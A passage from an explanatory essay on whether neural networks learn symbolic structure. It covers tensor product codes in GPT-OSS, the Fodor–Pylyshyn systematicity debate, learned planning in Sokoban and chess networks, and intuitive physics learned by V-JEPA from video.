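The researchers had to choose the roles in advance. They tried positions counted from the left, from the right and from both ends, roles defined by a letter's neighbours, and a single role for all letters, which discards the order. They trained ten networks for each combination of four network types and three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving lists of up to six letters). Average accuracy with positions counted from both ends was 97.3% for one of the 12 combinations and above 99% for the others. The single role always did badly. Roles defined by neighbours did worse than positions counted from both ends, even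 though there were 729 of them and only 21 positions, so having more numbers to adjust does not by itself explain the equation's success.

All these networks started from random weights, but the architecture of one accounts for much of the result. The plain feedforward network, like the one in Li and Webb's experiment, has a separate slot for each letter. Up to its first non-linear step, it multiplies each slot's vector by that slot's weights and adds up the results, which is already a tensor product code with one role per slot, whatever the weights. The recurrent network is better evidence because it reads one letter at a time with the same weights and has no slots. In all ten copies of the recurrent network that reverses lists, the equation still reproduced the network's behaviour with at least 99.98% accuracy.

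### Whole sentences in a full stop

A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, so it is not obvious which vector represents a sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector at the full stop, the first position where the model has access to the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then replaced the vector with the one produced by the equation. They did this for seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b.

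The decoder correctly reconstructed every sentence like "The spy helped the poet" from the equation's codes when the roles were subject, verb and object. For more complex sentences, positions counted from both ends worked much better than roles taken from a syntax tree, even when the researchers trained the decoder to produce a syntax tree. The full stop's vector therefore seems to store mainly a list of words in order. Hewitt and Manning's results are compatible with this, because they probed the vectors of the words themselves.

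Since the decoder was not part of the language models, this experiment shows what the vectors contain but not whether the models use it.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and language in GPT-OSS

For a test of use, McCoy and colleagues turned to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and let the model itself produce the answers. They gave it six tasks from four domains that people have traditionally described with symbols:

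- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- logic, in which the model picks the conclusion that follows from two premises
- computer code, in which it works out what a short Python program returns
- language, in which it turns a sentence into the passive, the present tense or a question

Vectors computed from the equation replaced the model's own at every layer, for all the text that varied between problems. With the best set of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on all six tasks.

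Each token's vector has to contain that token and all the earlier ones, and each of these roles combines two places, such as "the subject noun, within the vector of the adjective that describes the object". The code task needed 3,771 roles. On the three language tasks, using simple positions as roles worked nearly as well.

Because the code is a sum, researchers can edit one part of it. To replace one filler with another, they subtract the old pair and add the new one:

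$$E' = E - W(f_{\text{old}} \otimes r) + W(f_{\text{new}} \otimes r)$$

If the problem is −2 + 3 × −4 and the edit replaces 3 with 8, the answer should change from −14 to −34. Changing the role instead moves an item to another place. The researchers tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and on average the model gave the predicted answer in 90.3% of cases. These are some of the results:

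| Edit | Predicted answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8 |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Change which function the program calls | 95 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8 |

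An edit that moves an adjective might change only its position in the word order. To check this, the researchers compared pairs such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

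In both kinds of sentence, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change differs. Each edit worked at least 94% of the time on the kind of sentence it was made for. On the other kind, it worked at most 7% of the time in sentences with prepositional phrases, but up to 61% of the time in sentences with relative clauses. GPT-OSS therefore represents grammatical places, though word order still has some influence.

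The edits to relative clauses come close to the missing experiment on syntax trees, in which one change to the structure should affect several things at once. When the clause moves, its words have to appear elsewhere in the output, and in the study's example a verb also has to change from singular to plural. The test is still narrow because it omits pronouns and questions about the sentence's meaning.

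The researchers also edited only the word's own vector, leaving its traces in later vectors unchanged. This was usually enough to replace a word, but much less effective for moving one. A word's identity seems to be stored mostly in its own vector, while information about structure is spread over many vectors.

### Pairs the equation has never seen

With enough dimensions, the equation can store a separate vector for every pair of word and place, so it could fit even a network that encodes each pair independently. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld every list containing certain pairs, such as C in third place, when they fitted the equation, and then tested it on those lists. The equation could predict the network's code for "C in third place" only if that code had something in common with the codes for C elsewhere or for other letters in third place.

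The best remaining strategy would be to put the familiar letters in their places and guess where the others go. With $n$ letters left for $n$ places, the chance of getting all of them right is

$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

which is 1/2 for two letters, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. A single withheld pair tests nothing, because the last letter has only one place to go.

The researchers validated the test on two networks whose codes they had designed. One combined roles and fillers systematically, and the other used an unrelated random vector for every pair. The equation did well with both networks on familiar pairs, but only with the systematic one on withheld pairs.

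Nearly all the letter networks passed this test. All seven language models also passed, except in the first layer of some models. GPT-OSS passed on five of its six tasks. The table shows its scores with two pairs withheld, where the baseline is 50%. The penalty reduces the equation's use of unnecessary dimensions, which makes it harder to store each pair separately.

| Task | Without penalty (%) | With penalty (%) |
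|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8 | 43 |
| Logic | 79 | 94 |
| Code | 93 | 100 |
| Passive | 100 | 100 |
| Present tense | 100 | 100 |
| Questions | 100 | 100 |

These scores slightly overstate performance because the researchers used them to choose the strength of the penalty. Tests on other withheld pairs gave the same overall result.

Arithmetic is an awkward exception for a theory of symbols. The method may be at fault, since there are only ten digits and the researchers withheld three of them from each place, which left little data for fitting the equation. GPT-OSS may also represent numbers partly as quantities, which a code made of separate fillers would capture poorly. The edits to arithmetic problems worked very well, so the model does use these codes, but there is still no evidence that it builds them systematically from a number and a place.

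### What the equation leaves open

The researchers supplied the roles, and a good fit doesn't prove that the networks use exactly those. It shows that the equation contains everything needed for the task, but the equation may also contain more than that. The fit doesn't identify the exact binding scheme either, because several rival ways of binding with vectors are special cases of the same equation. It also doesn't explain how the networks produce their codes.

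The tasks are narrow as well. A short program could solve each of them perfectly, whereas most ordinary uses of language also require judgements about what is likely or appropriate.

Networks with such orderly codes often generalise badly. This is their most puzzling limit, because a tensor product code ought to make it easy to handle a familiar word in a new role. In a 2020 study cited by McCoy and colleagues, Kim and Linzen trained networks to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

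They suggest this is because training may shape only the codes for combinations that occur in it. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word in a lookup table. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen", at least according to the original reports. But if "queen" never occurred in the training text, nothing would move its vector to the right place. The same could be true of the networks in the 2026 study, because the researchers withheld pairs only from the equation, while the networks could learn from all of them.

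The letter networks did generalise in a weaker sense. The networks trained on 50,000 of the about 320 million possible lists of up to six letters handled new lists almost perfectly, but they had already seen each letter in each place. Fodor and Pylyshyn's original example is also of this easier kind, since anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" has met both nouns as subjects and as objects in other sentences.

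### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

*Connectionism and the language of thought* states the dilemma plainly. If networks only associate unstructured representations, they can't account for much of cognition. If their representations do have structure, they describe how the brain implements cognition and reveal nothing about cognition itself. (The article goes on to argue that the dilemma rests on a misunderstanding.)

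The results for GPT-OSS rule out the first option for the tasks studied. The model's codes have parts, and changing one part usually has the effect one would predict from the structure.

It is harder to say whether they implement a symbol system. On the classical view, a structured representation contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. The code for "cats chase dogs" in the example above consists of the numbers 4, 3, 3 and 1, and the vector for "cats", (1, 2), is not among the rows or columns. A classicist could therefore say that "cats" isn't really there and can't cause anything. But researchers can subtract one word and add another, and the model responds as if the input had changed, which is good evidence that a part can have its own effects without having its own location.

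The more a network's role and filler codes behave like classical constituents, the easier it is for critics to call the network an implementation of a classical system. Philosophers disagreed about this long before anyone found such codes in trained networks. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, argued that connectionists can account for systematic representations without implementing a classical system. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the alleged counterexamples, including Smolensky's. *On being systematically connectionist* reported in 1994 that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded the point in print.

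The second half of the dilemma depends heavily on the idea that an implementation is *merely* an implementation. McCoy and colleagues reply that even an exact implementation could matter, because a neural system can learn from data by gradient descent and may cope better with damage or noise. This reply is strong because Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that minds have structured representations but don't explain how a mind could acquire them, so an account of how they are learned would add to the classical theory.

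### Three readings of an imperfect fit

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions on symbols and networks. Eliminativists think that the success of neural networks allows theories of the mind to do without symbols. One group of them called symbols "occasionally useful but often misleading". Implementationalists, including Fodor, Pylyshyn and, in 1998, Marcus, think that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Smolensky's position, which he put forward in 1988 and calls limitivism, is that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. The study favours limitivism.

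The reported average success rate for the edits to GPT-OSS is 0.903. Because the edits usually work, the model must be using something like the symbols the researchers had in mind, though it does not use them exactly as a symbol system would, since about one edit in ten fails.

Eliminativists can point to the failures but have trouble explaining the successes, which should be much rarer if symbols are only a loose description. Implementationalists can explain the failures more easily, because the researchers guessed the roles, fitted the equation approximately and edited many vectors at once, so even a perfect symbol system might have scored below 1. The score is therefore much better evidence against eliminativism than against implementationalism.

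The second result comes from the vectors at the full stop. For complex sentences at GPT-OSS's middle layer, the separate decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's real vectors and 96% from the vectors computed by the equation. This is surprising because the decoder was trained on the real vectors. The paper's explanation is that the real vectors contain a noisy version of a symbolic structure, which the decoder learned to rely on, and that the equation supplies a clean version.

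This result favours limitivism more clearly than the first one does. An implementationalist could accept it and compare the noise to electrical noise in a chip, but a chip that garbled so many sentences would be a poor implementation of anything.

Eliminativists have a better answer, which is that the researchers give the equation the words and their positions, so it can restore information that the real vector has partly lost. The equation also removes variation that is noise only for a decoder that just has to repeat the sentence. GPT-OSS might use that variation to represent what the sentence suggests or what is likely to come next.

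The main experiment gives this objection some support. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the logic problems right, so cleaner codes had plenty of room to help, but its accuracy was about the same with the equation's codes as with its own. Its mistakes may come from later steps in the reasoning, but so far there is no sign that more purely symbolic codes would make the model work better.

Limitivism still fits both numbers most easily, but it would be more convincing if it specified the limit. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether networks should approach symbol systems with more training, greater size, higher numerical precision or less noise. Some of these versions can be tested, for example by repeating the edits on the published training snapshots of the Pythia models and checking whether their accuracy keeps rising towards 1 or levels off below it.

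### Does systematicity have to be a law?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, a reply to Smolensky first published in 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin made a further demand. Their argument rests on what Hadley, a researcher at Simon Fraser University, describes as a general principle of nomological necessity, which requires systematicity to follow from a mind's architecture as a matter of natural law. Under this principle, being able to design a systematic network with tensor products isn't enough, because the same designer could have built one that understands "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". Hadley considers the demand untenable and doubts that any other connectionist system of the time would have met it.

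In 1990 Smolensky could offer only a design. The 2026 study examined 120 small networks of four kinds, all of which developed codes close to his, and seven language models from several developers. The results suggest that networks trained by gradient descent generally learn to bind items to places when the task depends on which item is where, even if no designer builds this in.

The architecture alone does not guarantee structured codes. McCoy and colleagues also trained the same four kinds of networks to put letters into alphabetical order, a task where input order is irrelevant. The equation with a single role for all letters, which had failed on the other tasks, worked reasonably well on this one. Most of these networks still retained some information about order, but they relied on it much less.

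A law that holds only for certain learning tasks would be enough to explain why all thinking creatures are systematic, if they all have to learn in a world where it matters who chases whom. Fodor and McLaughlin could say that this condition settles the matter in their favor, because a law that depends on the task is not a law about the architecture. But most natural laws hold only under certain conditions.

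A classical architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity by itself either. A programmer can write a symbol system with a rule for "dogs chase cats" and no rule for "cats chase dogs". Classicists have to assume that the mind's rules are general, which is as much an extra assumption as the one connectionists make about the task. A standard strict enough to rule out learned systematicity would probably rule out the classical explanation too.

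A more serious problem for the connectionist is that the regularity covers only how networks represent combinations like those in their training data. If Kim and Linzen's networks are typical, it does not extend to a familiar word in a position where it never appeared during training. To test this, researchers would have to train the networks themselves on data without C in third place, then measure how reliably different architectures handle it there. Li and Webb's transformers succeeded on a similar test only when they had trained on enough different symbols, so a law of this kind may have to account for the variety of the training data as well as the task.

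## Planning that is programmed and planning that is learned

Binding items to places lets a network represent a situation. To plan, it must also work out how its actions would change that situation. Programmers have coded this ability by hand with great success in games and puzzles, but some networks have learned to plan without such code.

### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Its network starts with random weights. Given a position, the network returns a vector $\mathbf{p}$ of move probabilities and an estimate $v$ of how the game will end.

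A hand-written program, Monte Carlo tree search, uses both outputs. It plays out imagined continuations, favouring moves that the network considers probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. During training it ran 800 of these simulations before every move. The network then learned to imitate the search by minimising

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

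where $z$ is the actual result of the game (1, 0 or −1), $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is based on how often the search tried each move, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. A better network improves the search, which in turn provides better moves to imitate. Search is therefore built in at two places, as an attached program that chooses the moves and as a source of training data.

DeepMind also supplied the rules, which the search uses to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. The network's input and output have the shape of the board, and the typical number of legal moves determines how much random noise the search adds when exploring. Silver and colleagues list little other domain knowledge except a limit on the length of games.

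For chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games and 64 to train the network. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### Evidence for innate structure?

DeepMind described this kind of learning as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus argued in 2018 that AlphaZero and its predecessors were evidence for the opposite view, because programmers had built in tree search, convolution and the rules. He compared them with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had neither tree search nor the rules of its games. He assumed that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and inferred that the newer programs owed part of their strength to the extra innate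 structure. He also found it ironic that DeepMind had mastered complex board games only with built-in machinery for handling trees, since nativists had long argued that such machinery was innate.

One can reply that search is a general method, not knowledge of any game. Silver and colleagues call their search "general-purpose" and "domain-independent", and they used the same architecture and almost the same settings for all three games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method can be both general and strong. "The Bitter Lesson" also treats search as a general method.

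The reply is right that AlphaZero had little chess knowledge built in. Some of the structure DeepMind did build in turned out to be unnecessary. Marcus's examples of built-in structure included the special treatment of rotated and reflected Go boards in AlphaGo Zero, the previous program. AlphaZero did without it and still won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess and shogi, replacing the board-shaped output with a plain list of moves slowed training slightly but hardly changed the final result.

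But the reply doesn't refute Marcus, whose definition of innate algorithms explicitly includes general ones. The search also needs a perfect simulator of the game, and the rules in that simulator certainly are knowledge of the game. (MuZero, a successor from 2020, learned its own model of each game but kept the programmed search.)

Marcus's point about trees is weaker. A search tree contains possible futures, while a syntax tree groups the words of a sentence, so a program's need for search trees is little evidence that a child needs syntax trees. Marcus himself thinks people probably *learn* to search game trees. The success of a program with built-in search also can't show that a network without it couldn't plan.

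### A Sokoban player without a search program

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play the game by trial and reward, with no simulator to consult and no search program.

Their best design, DRC, has a memory in the shape of the puzzle's grid, with a set of numbers for each square. Each update combines information from neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and updates them three times before every move. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles solved after 20 million and 1 billion training steps by DRC(3,3) and other networks, including three with a structure designed for planning.

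| Network | Structure for planning | 20 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet (deep convolutional network) | None | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM with a flat memory | None | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | Network shaped like a search tree | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | Imitates a standard planning algorithm | 12 | 56 |

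The specialised designs did worse than the general convolutional ones, though they might have suited other tasks better. VIN did suit a simpler maze task, where it solved 80% of mazes after a million steps, compared with 30% for DRC. After ten million steps, DRC was slightly ahead, 99% to 97%. As Manning would have expected, built-in structure that fit the task reduced the data needed, but the advantage did not last.

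Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. DRC(3,3) had trained on puzzles with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on puzzles with seven. DRC networks also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles when they were made to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start, which gave them extra time to compute. An LSTM with a flat memory did not improve with the extra time.

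### Reading a plan and changing it

Good behaviour could still come from many rules of thumb. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a DRC(3,3) network. They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". These facts depend on what the agent does later, so they are not visible on the board. Each probe was linear and used only the 32 numbers stored for one square. The probes did far better than similar probes that used the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares helped little, so the network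 seems to store its plan for each square at the matching place in its memory.

The researchers could then watch plans form. They made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra internal updates. On average over 1,000 puzzles, the plan in its memory predicted its later actions better after more updates. In individual puzzles, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one puzzle, the agent first planned to push a box into a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the way, and then switched to a longer route. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, but the evidence for that part of the definition consists mostly of examples.

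To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed 200 puzzles in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either. It normally chose the short route. They changed the agent's memory by adding vectors from the probe, much like the later edits to Othello-GPT's board. They added the vector for "never" on the short route, and the vector for the direction leading into the long route at its start. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent.

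| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, vectors from the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, vectors from the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest. This makes the result more convincing than if they had marked every step. The results for boxes are weaker, but still well above those for random vectors.

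Snapshots from training support the same conclusion, since the network began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found similar plans in DRC(1,1), which has a single layer and a single update per move, but could plan only for the short term. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced plans in DRC(3,3) to parts of the memory that directly represent a tendency to move in a certain direction.

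### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program trained the same way as AlphaZero. It normally uses tree search, but its network can also choose moves without it. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with 15 layers and one vector for each square of the board.

They used puzzles with a single best line of play and looked for signs of the third move in that line, the player's second. They replaced the vectors of individual squares with vectors from a slightly altered position. Replacing the vector for the square where the third move would end had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move. Blocking a single attention link between the squares where the first and third moves would end also had a large effect. A probe could also predict the third move from the network's activations.

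This is evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search program does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

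A network can also look ahead correctly and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the same network would choose after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output did not. Jenner's three tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. In 87.3% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

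The preference for safety is probably useful in most games. The last three layers raised the network's rating from 1,117 to 2,268 when it played without search, even though they discarded some winning moves.

### How strong is chess without search?

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is $\Delta$ points higher than another's, the expected share of the points is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

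so a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, consider a newer Leela transformer the strongest network without search and give its rating as 2,374. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that it won all five games against a human rated above 2,100.

The word "grandmaster" in that title is stronger than the evidence supports. The network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) had a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games but only 2,299 in a tournament of chess programs. Miłosz and colleagues note that nobody has tested any of these networks in slow games, and they prefer the term "master" strength.

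These networks play without search, but their training data came from search. The Leela transformer learned to reproduce how often a tree search tried each move. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), other such networks learned from positions annotated by Stockfish, which also searches. Chess is therefore weaker evidence that planning can develop without a planner than Sokoban, where the networks needed up to a billion steps of practice but no search. Choosing a chess move takes a single pass through the network, but the total computation also includes the search that produced the training data.

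Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the Leela transformer through self-play without tree search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 81% of puzzles with a forced mate in four moves, up from 77%. The largest rating gain was about 17 ± 8 points. Training on puzzles alone improved puzzle-solving more but lowered its rating by 258 points, so improving at tactics doesn't necessarily improve overall play.

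### Does programmed search still help?

Programmed search still adds a great deal of playing strength. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network rated 1,658 without search reached 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card. Under the Elo formula, that 1,593-point gap means odds of about 9,600 to 1. The gains shrink as search increases, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. Search might also add less to a stronger network, and nobody has tested whether this one looks ahead internally.

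Leela's overridden puzzles are more direct evidence, because that network does look ahead. Sandmann and colleagues report that the tree search used to produce its training targets would put almost all its weight on the correct move, so adding search should correct many of these mistakes.

The result is similar in Sokoban. A large DRC network solved 80% of the hardest puzzles in under 48 minutes. A programmed tree search guided by the small DRC(1,1) solved 94%, but took ten hours. This shows that search can solve puzzles that a larger network with learned planning does not. The comparison doesn't show which method uses time better, because Guez and colleagues did not give both the same amount of time.

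Programmed search also makes better use of extra time. A DRC network gains a few percent from waiting, and a chess transformer without search gains nothing, because it always performs the same number of steps. This limits it in positions that require long calculation. The Leela transformer, used without search, solved 99.9% of mates in one but only 58.0% of mates in five. A complete search of the possible moves would find every such mate, given enough time.

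Unusual positions don't always favour search, however. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a transformer recognising a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and finding the only move that draws. This is a selected example, so it doesn't show how often the network does this. Bush and colleagues also found that Sokoban plans adapted when walls appeared or disappeared during a puzzle, which never happened in training. Marcus pointed out that AlphaZero might need retraining from scratch for a board of a different size.

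### A memory shaped like the board

DRC had no built-in planner, but its architecture helped a great deal. Its grid-shaped memory kept neighbouring squares next to each other, and its repeated updates let it build a route step by step. Convolution let the network apply what it learned about pushing a box in one place to other places. Othello-GPT lacked this advantage and seems to have learned many versions of its rules separately.

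The grid probably mattered more than recurrence. The LSTM had recurrence but a flat memory, and it solved only 74% of the puzzles. The ResNet had no memory between moves and solved 96%, and Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in it too. Leela's transformer also has a separate vector for every square. We still don't know whether a general network can learn to plan without a map supplied by its designers.

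These results support the structure claim, since the Sokoban network represents future actions and uses them to choose its moves. They give less support to Marcus's emphasis on trees. The network's plans look like arrows on a map, extended from both ends at once, and nobody has found an explicit search tree in its memory.

The Sokoban network is a counterexample to the innateness claim if the claim is that engineers must program a planning algorithm to get planning. It doesn't count against building in places and paths, which were on Marcus's 2018 list, because its designers gave it the places and it learned only the paths.

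## Object knowledge learned from video

The Sokoban network was given a grid of squares, but an infant has to pick out objects and places from a constantly changing image. Many psychologists think evolution has provided some of the knowledge this requires. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) reported that a network with no built-in knowledge of objects learned from ordinary videos to tell possible events from impossible ones. LeCun, one of the researchers, had told Marcus that none of Marcus's ten candidates needed to be innate.

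### What infants expect of objects

Elizabeth Spelke, whose work supplied part of Marcus's list, calls the infant's endowment core knowledge. Spelke, in *Précis of What Babies Know*, credits infants with at least six core systems, which concern places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core Knowledge*, give the object system three principles:

- cohesion: objects move as connected, bounded wholes
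- continuity: objects move on connected, unobstructed paths
- contact: objects do not affect one another at a distance

By the principle of continuity, a ball that rolls behind a screen still exists there and can't pass through a wall. The psychologist Renée Baillargeon derives similar expectations from the single principle that objects persist as they are in time and space.

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant watches two similar events, one possible and one physically impossible. Longer looking at the impossible event suggests that it went against an expectation. In 1985, Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman let five-month-olds get used to a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. Then they put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the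 box and stopped against it. In the impossible event, the screen swung all the way over, as if the box were no longer there. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they were already used to seeing the full swing.

Other expectations come later. *Early knowledge of object motion*, a paper from the early 1990s, reports that six-month-olds expected a hidden object's path to be connected and unobstructed, but did not seem to expect it to be smooth, as inertia requires. The expectation of smooth motion was only emerging at eight to ten months. On the paper's interpretation, children add to a core that stays constant.

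Hespos (2012) concludes in a review that some core principles are present "as early as we can test for them". But the infants in experiments like the one with the screen are already months old, so they have had time to learn.

### How V-JEPA learns and how to surprise it

Garrido and colleagues studied V-JEPA, a transformer for video. It divides a three-second clip of 16 frames into patches that are 16 by 16 pixels in size and two frames long, which makes 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 patches. During training, a masking program hides large blocks of the picture, each in the same place for the whole clip. An encoder turns the visible patches into vectors, and a second network, the predictor, has to work out the vectors of the hidden ones. Training minimises

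$$L = \lVert p(f(x)) - \bar{f}(y) \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the visible part, $y$ the hidden part, $f$ the encoder and $p$ the predictor. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. $\bar{f}$ is a copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow the original's. Without some such safeguard, the encoder could make the task trivial by giving every patch the same vector.

Predicting vectors instead of pixels lets the encoder leave out unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

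For the violation-of-expectation test, the researchers fix the weights, show the network a few frames and let it predict the vectors for the next ones. Its "surprise" is simply the prediction error,

$$S_t = \lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{z}_t$ is the prediction and $z_t$ is what the encoder computes from the frames that really follow. Suppose that a ball has rolled behind a screen and that the vectors have only two numbers. The network predicts (0.8, 0.3) for the moment when the ball should come out. If the encoder gives (0.7, 0.4) for the video in which it does and (0.1, 0.9) for the one in which it has vanished, the errors are 0.2 and 1.3. The network passes if its average error is higher for the impossible video. Guessing would pass half the pairs.

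### Which principles the network learned

The main V-JEPA model passed 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer animations. It passed 66% on GRASP, which also uses animations but covers more principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. The researchers chose the number of context frames that worked best for each principle, so these scores are upper estimates, but using the same number for every principle lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly.

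To see what the network had learned, the researchers trained five copies of a smaller version on tutorial videos and compared them with 20 untrained networks. The table shows the percentage of pairs passed for each principle on which training made a significant difference.

| Principle | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence (objects don't vanish) | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
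| Continuity (objects don't jump) | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Permanence | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Support (unsupported objects fall) | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

Training did not significantly improve the network's results on GRASP's tests of constant colour, solidity and collision, or on InfLevel-lab's tests of gravity and solidity. The InfLevel-lab tests were not a fair measure of the network, because they depend on an earlier scene that it could not keep in memory. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the network does badly when objects interact because its frame rate is low and such interactions are rare in its training videos.

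V-JEPA partly succeeds when judged by Spelke's principles. Her continuity principle says that objects move on paths that are both connected and unobstructed, and the network seems to have learned only that they are connected. It fails on collisions, so there is no good evidence that it learned her contact principle either. Its results also don't follow the order in which infants succeed. Infants expect unobstructed paths (solidity) before they expect inertia, whereas V-JEPA shows a small gain on inertia and none on solidity.

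On IntPhys's private test set, the main model failed at most 0.3% of video pairs for each principle, while people failed 12.5 to 30%. Both did worse when judging single videos, especially when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

### Pixels, words and less video

Garrido and colleagues compared V-JEPA with VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing pixels, and with two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These three models did only marginally better than untrained networks. The language models aren't quite comparable, because they had to identify the impossible video in words, and Gemini's refusals to choose (10 to 15% of cases) counted as errors.

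The researchers credit V-JEPA's success to prediction in a learned space. But VideoMAEv2 was also trained on different data, and the contrast became less sharp when Cosmos-Predict1-4B, which predicts compressed codes designed for generating images, later scored 85.4% on IntPhys.

V-JEPA needed little variety in its training data. The full set of tutorials contains about 15 years of video, but when trained on a random sample of 128 hours, the network still got more than 70% of pairs right on every principle tested in IntPhys. The type of video mattered more. When trained only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, the network scored close to chance.

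The 128 hours include only unique video. The researchers kept the total amount of training constant, so the network went through those hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video.

### Harder scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by using realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and moving cameras, and by keeping objects out of sight for longer. The benchmark covers permanence, constant shape and structure, continuity, and solidity. Each scene has four videos, and an outcome that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other. A network therefore can't pass by preferring one kind of outcome. The table gives accuracy in percent.

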